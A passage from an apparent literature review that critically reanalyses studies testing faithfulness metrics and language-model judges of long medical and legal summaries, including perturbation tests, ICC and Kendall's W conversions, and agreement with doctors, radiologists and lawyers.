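Mujahid and colleagues applied harmless edits to summaries of much longer documents, in a study published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They used three collections:

| Collection | Summaries | Average source length (tokens) | Average summary length (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 260 | 6,131 | 12.5 |
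| Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights | 351 | 10,840 | 4.2 |
| Groups of computer-science papers | 100 | 14,652 | 43.2 |

GPT-4o edited each human-written summary in seven ways, much like those in the test by Ramprasad and Wallace. Mujahid and colleagues then scored the original and edited versions with six metrics, using the passage search described in the previous section. MiniCheck could also take in the whole document. The table shows average scores for the court judgments:

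| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Synonyms | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
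| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

AlignScore's average fell by 0.14 when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, from just above a threshold of 0.5 to well below it. BARTScore fell by about half after several edits. The paper converts BARTScore to a scale from 0 to 1, where most of its values are tiny, so even a drop of 0.07 is proportionally large.

Mujahid and colleagues attribute the fall in BARTScore to legal language, but copying from the source could also explain it. The original legal summaries scored 0.16, compared with 0.03 in the other two collections, possibly because their wording is closer to the source's. If so, rewording them would remove the similarity that raised their scores. Scores in the other two collections were already too low to fall much.

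In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found similar weaknesses without editing any texts. They tested five metrics on 11 datasets and found a bias against outputs that reword the source heavily or draw on distant parts of it. Plain-language summaries of long hospital records would probably do both.

### Were the negated summaries still correct?

The largest drops came from edits meant to add negatives without changing the meaning, such as turning "expensive" into "not inexpensive". MiniCheck, which was otherwise very steady, fell from 0.84 to 0.40 on the legal summaries. Mujahid and colleagues take this as a sign that it handles logically equivalent negation badly, especially in law.

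Their own check of the edits gives reason for doubt. They used an entailment model to compare each edited sentence with the original summary, and it marked 56 percent of the negated legal sentences as contradictions, compared with at most 3 percent for any other edit. Some edits did reverse the meaning. In an example printed in the paper, the edit changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid flow into a statement that they do not.

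If 56 percent of the negated sentences were really false, MiniCheck's score should have fallen. Suppose that it gave the false sentences 0.05 on average and the rest 0.84, as before. The expected score would be

$$0.44 \times 0.84 + 0.56 \times 0.05 = 0.40$$

Mujahid and colleagues observed this same score. The same calculation for UniEval gives 0.39, which also matches. These metrics may therefore have been detecting real errors, while metrics whose scores barely changed may have missed them. On the science fiction stories, the check marked 68 percent of negated sentences as contradictions, yet AlignScore rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20.

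The calculation is inconclusive because the entailment model may also misread negatives. Mujahid and colleagues argue that the model checked sentences one at a time and could have missed that the whole summary kept its meaning. Someone would have to compare the edited summaries with the judgments by hand. Until then, the negation results are weak evidence against MiniCheck, though Ramprasad and Wallace found a similar weakness on shorter texts.

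### Broad claims and wider passages

Some claims summarise a whole document instead of reporting one detail. To identify them, Mujahid and colleagues calculated how similar a summary sentence $s$ is, on average, to all $n$ sentences $d_i$ of the source:

$$\text{Sim}(s, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{e}_s, \mathbf{e}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_s$ and $\mathbf{e}_i$ are the sentences' embeddings, and the cosine is close to 1 when they have similar meanings. In one judgment, for example, the Court found that a conscientious objector had lacked procedural safeguards. Its reasons included the make-up of an interview board, the role of the defence minister and the limited powers of the reviewing court. A sentence about the lack of safeguards could resemble many parts of the judgment without any single passage proving it.

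On the court judgments, scores fell as this similarity rose, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. UniEval and MiniCheck changed less. On the computer-science papers, scores from many metrics showed the opposite trend, perhaps because several papers in a group stated the same claim. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that metrics are less reliable when the evidence is spread out. That is plausible, but without human labels, a low score could also mean that the broad claims had less support.

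They also varied how much text they gave the metrics around each retrieved sentence. For the judgments, the average scores were:

| Metric | Sentence alone | One neighbour on each side | Two neighbours on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The paper interprets the rise in AlignScore as an improvement. Higher scores are more correct if the human-written summaries are faithful, but a useful metric also has to give unfaithful summaries low scores, and the test did not deliberately include any. Suppose two neighbours on each side raised AlignScore from 0.36 to 0.64 for faithful summaries and from 0.10 to 0.60 for unfaithful ones. The average score would rise, but the gap between faithful and unfaithful summaries would shrink from 0.26 to 0.04. This is a real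 possibility, since more source text usually lowered agreement with clinicians in the hospital study.

For the same reason, a rise of only 0.03 in its score doesn't necessarily make SummaC-ZS a worse metric. It compares individual sentences, so it makes little use of the sentences around them, but the figures don't show whether it separates good legal summaries from bad ones.

### Is legal text harder for the metrics?

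Scores can rise for some summaries and fall for others, which leaves the average unchanged. Mujahid and colleagues therefore also measured the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|M_{\text{edited}}^{(i)} - M_{\text{original}}^{(i)}\right|$$

The changes were largest for the court judgments, smaller for the stories and smallest for the computer-science papers. The researchers conclude that legal text makes metrics less stable.

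The length of the summaries could produce the same order. A summary's score is an average over its sentences, so random changes cancel out more in a longer summary. If these changes were independent and equally large in every collection, the size of the average change would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences. It would be about 1.7 times as large for a 4.2-sentence legal summary as for a 12.5-sentence story summary, and 3.2 times as large as for a 43.2-sentence summary of papers. Summary length can't explain the consistent falls in AlignScore and BARTScore, but it makes the overall ranking of subjects unreliable. Comparing individual sentences would avoid the problem.

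A better test for medicine and law would combine planted errors with harmless edits and have specialists check both. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses a similar design, but it tests judges on the actions of AI agents working with patient records rather than on summaries. Each altered copy of a correct action record contains one error, such as a dose ten times too high or the wrong patient's record number. In 60 copies with a wrong code for a test, drug or referral, the agent's final answer stays the same, so a judge has to check the steps to find the error.

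The study also includes 60 harmless edits, which reorder data fields or add a trailing zero to a number. But safety rules discourage doctors from writing a dose as "5.0 mg" because a hurried reader may see 50, so someone who knows how clinicians use the text has to decide which edits are harmless.

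## Language-model judges checked against doctors and lawyers

Sometimes only a clinician can tell whether a statement in a medical summary is wrong, so language-model judges of these summaries need to be tested against clinicians. Many studies now do this, and most report good agreement. But few of them test faithfulness separately, and the same result can look strong or weak depending on how agreement is measured. Researchers have hardly begun to test judges of legal summaries against lawyers.

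### The overall picture in healthcare

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Only 21 used judges mainly on clinical documentation, such as notes and summaries. The others covered tasks like diagnosis, counselling and answering patients' questions. A minority of the studies reported agreement with human experts in a form that the reviewers could compare:

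| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identical verdicts | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These figures come from very different tasks. The highest kappa, for example, is for GPT-4o rating the quality of medical images. Other reports of high agreement also often have little to do with faithfulness. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1 percent agreement with physicians, but on answers to patients' questions about surgery. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a judge's scores for clinical notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset, but the rubrics measured the notes' general quality.

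The most relevant result in the review comes from VeriFact, a 2025 system that splits a hospital summary into single statements and checks each against the patient's record. It agreed with experts on 89 percent of 13,290 statements. The test is large and covers the right task, but percent agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. If the experts accepted 89 percent of the statements, a program that accepted everything would do equally well. In another study in the review, a judge agreed with the experts 80 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.59.

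The choice of which expert verdict to compare the judge with can matter even more. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51 percent. When experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them, so the first measure counts every disputed case as agreement.

Li and colleagues also point out that nobody has run a large controlled comparison of different kinds of judges on the same clinical task. Without one, readers have to compare the designs of studies to explain why their results disagree.

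### High agreement on quality, but missed inventions

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, report some of the most encouraging results for clinical summaries. Language models had summarised three to five earlier visits for a doctor about to see the patient. Seven physicians rated the summaries on nine attributes, including whether they were accurate, thorough, well organised and free of stigmatising language. The researchers used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, had an agreement of 0.818 with the physicians. Rating a summary took it 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, compared with about 10 minutes and an estimated $50 for a physician.

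The figure of 0.818 is an intraclass correlation (ICC), and it is higher than an ordinary correlation would be. Croxford and colleagues compared the physicians' median score with the median of seven runs of the judge. They then used a form of ICC that estimates how reliable the average of the two would be. If $r$ is the consistency between the physicians and the judge, this form gives

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

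An ICC of 0.818 therefore corresponds to an $r$ of 0.69, which is also the median correlation in the review. The paper's secondary measure, Krippendorff's alpha, supports this reading:

| Judge | Reported ICC | Consistency of physicians and judge ($r$) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
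| Mixtral 8×22B, no examples | 0.733 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.332 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Mixtral is the exception because its scores were typically a point higher than the physicians'. This form of ICC ignores a constant difference, so a judge that always added one point could still get a perfect ICC, but the difference would lower its alpha. o3-mini's scores were also somewhat lenient, usually equal to the physicians' or one point higher. A hospital that used such a judge to reject summaries below a fixed score would let too many through.

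The ICC also provides little evidence about faithfulness. The width of its confidence interval (0.772 to 0.854) suggests that it combines about 300 scores, roughly eight for each of the 40 summaries. If physicians usually gave high marks for readability and low marks for synthesis, a judge could raise its agreement by doing the same, without telling good summaries from bad ones. Only the attribute "Accurate" directly covers invented information, and the paper reports no separate ICC for it. A judge with a correlation of 0.79 on seven attributes and zero on "Accurate" would still average 0.69 across all eight.

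In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) looked at invented information separately and got a much worse result. Six open models summarised 30 Russian patient records for radiologists about to interpret an abdominal scan. Experts judged the 180 summaries by consensus, and two small open models, Qwen3-14b and Mistral-small-24b, then judged them on the same criteria. The experts found nine hallucinations in the summaries by one model, Qwen3-32B, and each judge model detected only two.

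Nine cases is a small sample, and the 95 percent interval for the detection rate of two in nine runs from 3 to 60 percent. Even 60 percent would be too low for a judge working alone.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- **Task:** Croxford and colleagues measured overall quality, while the count of missed hallucinations concerns faithfulness alone.
- **Model:** The strongest judge in the first study was a reasoning model. Both judges in the second were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards.
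- **Prompt:** The first study spent considerable effort on its prompt, which defined the grades for each attribute and included examples. The second adapted the instructions given to its experts.
- **Statistic:** An ICC over many scores can stay high when a judge misses rare inventions, but a detection rate can't.

The choice of model clearly matters, since ICCs in the first study ranged from 0.18 to 0.80 without worked examples. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a 32-billion-parameter open model reached 0.72 in that study, only slightly below GPT-4o. The results of Croxford and colleagues don't rule out that o3-mini would also have missed most of the nine hallucinations.

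One of their examples does show a judge detecting the kind of error that matters in hospital records. The physicians had given a summary 3 out of 5 for organisation, and o3-mini gave the same score because one statement was out of chronological order. Using a panel of o3-mini agents didn't help, because they missed the mistake and gave the summary 5. Two agents, one told to score high and the other low, both praised its chronological order, and the agent in charge accepted their verdict.

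The Moscow group behind the second study later tested six open judges, apparently on the same summaries. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, varied the rating scale from 4 to 10 points and measured agreement with radiologists by Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$. The best overall result was 0.66, which looks respectable. But for two sets of ratings, $W$ relates to Spearman's correlation $\rho$ by

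$$W = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

so a $W$ of 0.5 means no correlation at all. (The paper marks results as significant from 0.59, which is where significance would begin for two sets of ratings of 180 summaries.) The table converts the results for Mistral, the best judge overall, on a 5-point scale:

| Criterion | Kendall's $W$ | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Completeness | 0.73 | 0.46 |
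| Coherence and structure | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Redundancy | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Agreement was moderate on relevance and completeness and poor on the rest. The judges could also be inconsistent. Mistral rated the completeness of one summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7, but only 4 out of 10, although it listed the same faults each time.

### Radiologists who disagreed with each other

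In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) used a newer judge, GPT-5, and combined planted changes with labels from radiologists. They edited the conclusions of CT and MRI reports, for example by changing "mild" to "severe" or removing a finding. Six language models then summarized the original and edited reports in plain language for patients. GPT-5 extracted each finding with its location, severity and certainty, and used this information to judge the summaries of the edited reports.

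Two resident radiologists rated 105 of these cases, all summarised by GPT-5-mini. They also received the list of changed terms. The study measured agreement by macro F1, which calculates an F1 score for each possible verdict and averages them. It also tested MedGemma, an open medical model, as a second judge:

| Question | GPT-5 and radiologist A | GPT-5 and radiologist B | A and B | MedGemma and A | MedGemma and B |
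|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the unchanged facts preserved? | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Is the degree of certainty right? | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Does the summary reflect the edits? | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Does it add information? | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| **Overall** | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, as the paper concludes, but the radiologists barely agreed with each other. Their average F1 scores on the three yes-or-no questions were between 0.46 and 0.54, about what guessing would produce. If two people each flag 20 percent of summaries at random, the F1 score is 0.2 for the flagged summaries and 0.8 for the others, which averages 0.5, and any other shared rate gives the same average.

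Only the question about the edits gave clearly better results. It had three possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.33. It was also the easiest to answer, because both the radiologists and the judge knew which terms to look for. These labels can't show whether GPT-5 is a good judge of faithfulness in general.

Despite its medical training, MedGemma did worse overall than GPT-5, a stronger general model, and may have called nearly every summary faithful. It scored 0.46 against radiologist A on preserved facts, and the score varied by only 0.01 when the researchers resampled the cases. A judge that called every summary faithful would get the same score and variation if A had accepted about 85 percent of them.

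Each judge also ranked a summariser from its own family highest for preserving facts, with GPT-5 favouring GPT-5-mini and MedGemma favouring its own summaries. Paschali and colleagues call MedGemma's self-preference marginal, and GPT-5-mini may actually have been the best. But Li and colleagues warn that related models can miss the same errors, and that risk remains when GPT-5 judges GPT-5-mini.

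Some of the disagreement probably came from the definition of an error. Under a strict definition, advice to see a doctor about a finding is an error if the report didn't contain it, even though the advice may be sensible. At least two of the three raters (GPT-5 and the two radiologists) found added information in 66 of the 105 summaries. The researchers counted 100 additions, of which 45 were recommendations for follow-up and only two were invented diseases or conditions.

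### When is a medical inference an error?

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) argues that strict judges penalise normal medical reasoning. In the study, a language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. These are standard clinical notes with four parts: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the assessment and the plan.

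A strict judge, told to flag any claim that the conversation didn't state directly, flagged 35.2 percent of claims on average. A second judge accepted paraphrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably make, and it received entries from medical reference databases to help it match terms and diagnoses. It flagged 9.1 percent, close to the 10.4 percent that human annotators flagged.

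The paper prints one transcript and its note. The patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria but never names a diagnosis. The note lists peptic ulcer disease, which the strict judge rejected and the second judge accepted. The argument for accepting the diagnosis is that a note has to interpret what the patient says, and penalising this could push developers towards systems that only transcribe.

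Many of the strict judge's extra rejections had nothing to do with inference, however. The paper lists ten claims from this example that only the strict judge rejected. Five of them only restated the source in medical terms, such as "nausea without emesis" for nausea without vomiting, or used a drug's generic name in place of its brand name. A faithful summary can use different words for the same fact, so rejecting these was a mistake even under the strict rule that *TRUE* applied to news. Only the other five are open to dispute.

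The match between 9.1 and 10.4 percent is also weak evidence that the second judge was right, because similar averages can hide different verdicts on individual claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge could flag 91 and the annotators 104 without a single claim in common. They would still agree on 80.5 percent of the claims, but the judge would have caught none of the errors the annotators found. The study reports no claim-by-claim agreement and mentions only one checker, a doctor. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, calls for at least two independent experts per review. The second judge had both a new prompt and the databases, so the results can't separate their effects.

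The example note supports a stricter reading. It gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years, but he said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. The note also gives his age as 54, which the transcript never mentions, though it could have come from his chart. Both details affect whether he qualifies for lung cancer screening, which United States guidelines recommend from age 50 for people with at least 20 pack-years who quit within the past 15 years. This patient quit ten years ago, so he would qualify if he had smoked two packs a day, but the note would suggest that he doesn't.

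Some of the inferences the second judge accepted are questionable too. The note describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress". The judge's rules allow this phrase when vital signs are normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also proposes referral to a specialist if symptoms persist. That is standard care, but the doctor never suggested it, and a later reader would assume the doctor had.

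The paper says both judges still catch real fabrications. Its breakdown of the example lists an invented family history of colorectal cancer and an invented allergy. Neither claim appears in the printed note, so these examples don't show that the second judge would catch the errors a summariser actually makes.

Other systems that reuse a note can also present an inferred diagnosis as more certain than it was. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a way to measure this. Researchers add a diagnosis to a note, have a language model summarise the versions with and without it, and ask a judge whether the diagnosis is absent, possible or confirmed in the summaries. A confirmed diagnosis would be the most dangerous outcome, because one model's guess would have become part of the patient's history.

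Both sides are reasonable, and a judge could accommodate both by labeling each claim as stated, inferred or unsupported. A doctor signing the note could then approve "peptic ulcer disease" as an inference and delete the smoking figure. A single hallucination rate doesn't separate inferred claims from unsupported ones, so rates from studies with different rules aren't comparable.

### Thinner evidence in law

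No legal study has nearly as many labels as VeriFact, which covers 13,290 statements. The most direct test, by Zhong and Litman on Canadian court decisions, used 50 summaries, too few to show whether GPT-4o is a mediocre or good judge of legal summaries.

*Gavel*, published in January 2026, works with much longer material, evaluating summaries of case files by extracting the facts on a checklist and comparing them. *Gavel* checked the extraction and comparison against trained undergraduates, not lawyers. For an item such as the filing date, undergraduates are probably good enough. In *FRANK*, trained online workers agreed almost perfectly with an expert about errors in news summaries.

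Legal training matters more when a small difference in wording changes the outcome. For example, a court can dismiss a claim "with prejudice", which bars the claimant from suing over it again, or "without prejudice", which doesn't. A student might count the two as a match because both say "dismissed".

A checklist also mainly tests coverage. It can show that a summary omits the remedy or gives the wrong date, but it may miss an invented statement that matches no item on the list. Good agreement with experts on a checklist is therefore only partial evidence that a judge can detect unfaithful summaries.

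A February 2026 study of Indian court judgments reports a law expert's evaluation alongside SummaC and named-entity scores. Named-entity precision is the share of the names in a summary that also occur in the source:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{names in the summary that occur in the source}}{\text{all names in the summary}}$$

Like SummaC, it is meant to measure faithfulness, but it checks only names. Suppose a judgment orders Mehta to pay Rao, and the summary says Rao must pay Mehta. Every name occurs in the source, so the precision is 1 even though the summary reverses the result. A correct summary that shortens "the State of Maharashtra" to "Maharashtra" could lose points if the program requires exact matches.

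An expert's overall opinion of a summary can also depend on its coverage, clarity or persuasiveness, so it may differ from SummaC's score because the two measure different things. A single expert's opinion also can't show how much another lawyer would have disagreed.

In a 2025 Swiss study, three legally trained annotators checked only ten cases. A sample that small is useful for finding obvious problems with an evaluation method, but it can't establish the method's accuracy. Even if a judge agreed with the annotators on all ten cases, its true rate of agreement could be as low as 69 percent (the lower end of the 95 percent interval). Ten cases are also too few to separate faithfulness from coverage or style.

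### The comparison that is still missing

No study appears to have tested the same judge on news, medicine and law using expert faithfulness labels collected under the same rules. Ramprasad and colleagues collected such labels for summaries of news articles, bills and medical papers, but they didn't test any language-model judges. Zhong and Litman later ran GPT-4o and other judges on the bills and medical papers, but not on the news articles.

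Running a current judge on all three sets would be inexpensive, but the answer would be uncertain because the two doctors found few errors and the two attorneys often disagreed about which sentences were wrong. A better test would need more summaries from current models and at least two specialists per summary, who agree beforehand on whether a reasonable inference counts as an error. Planting serious errors in the summaries would also show how many the judge misses in each field.
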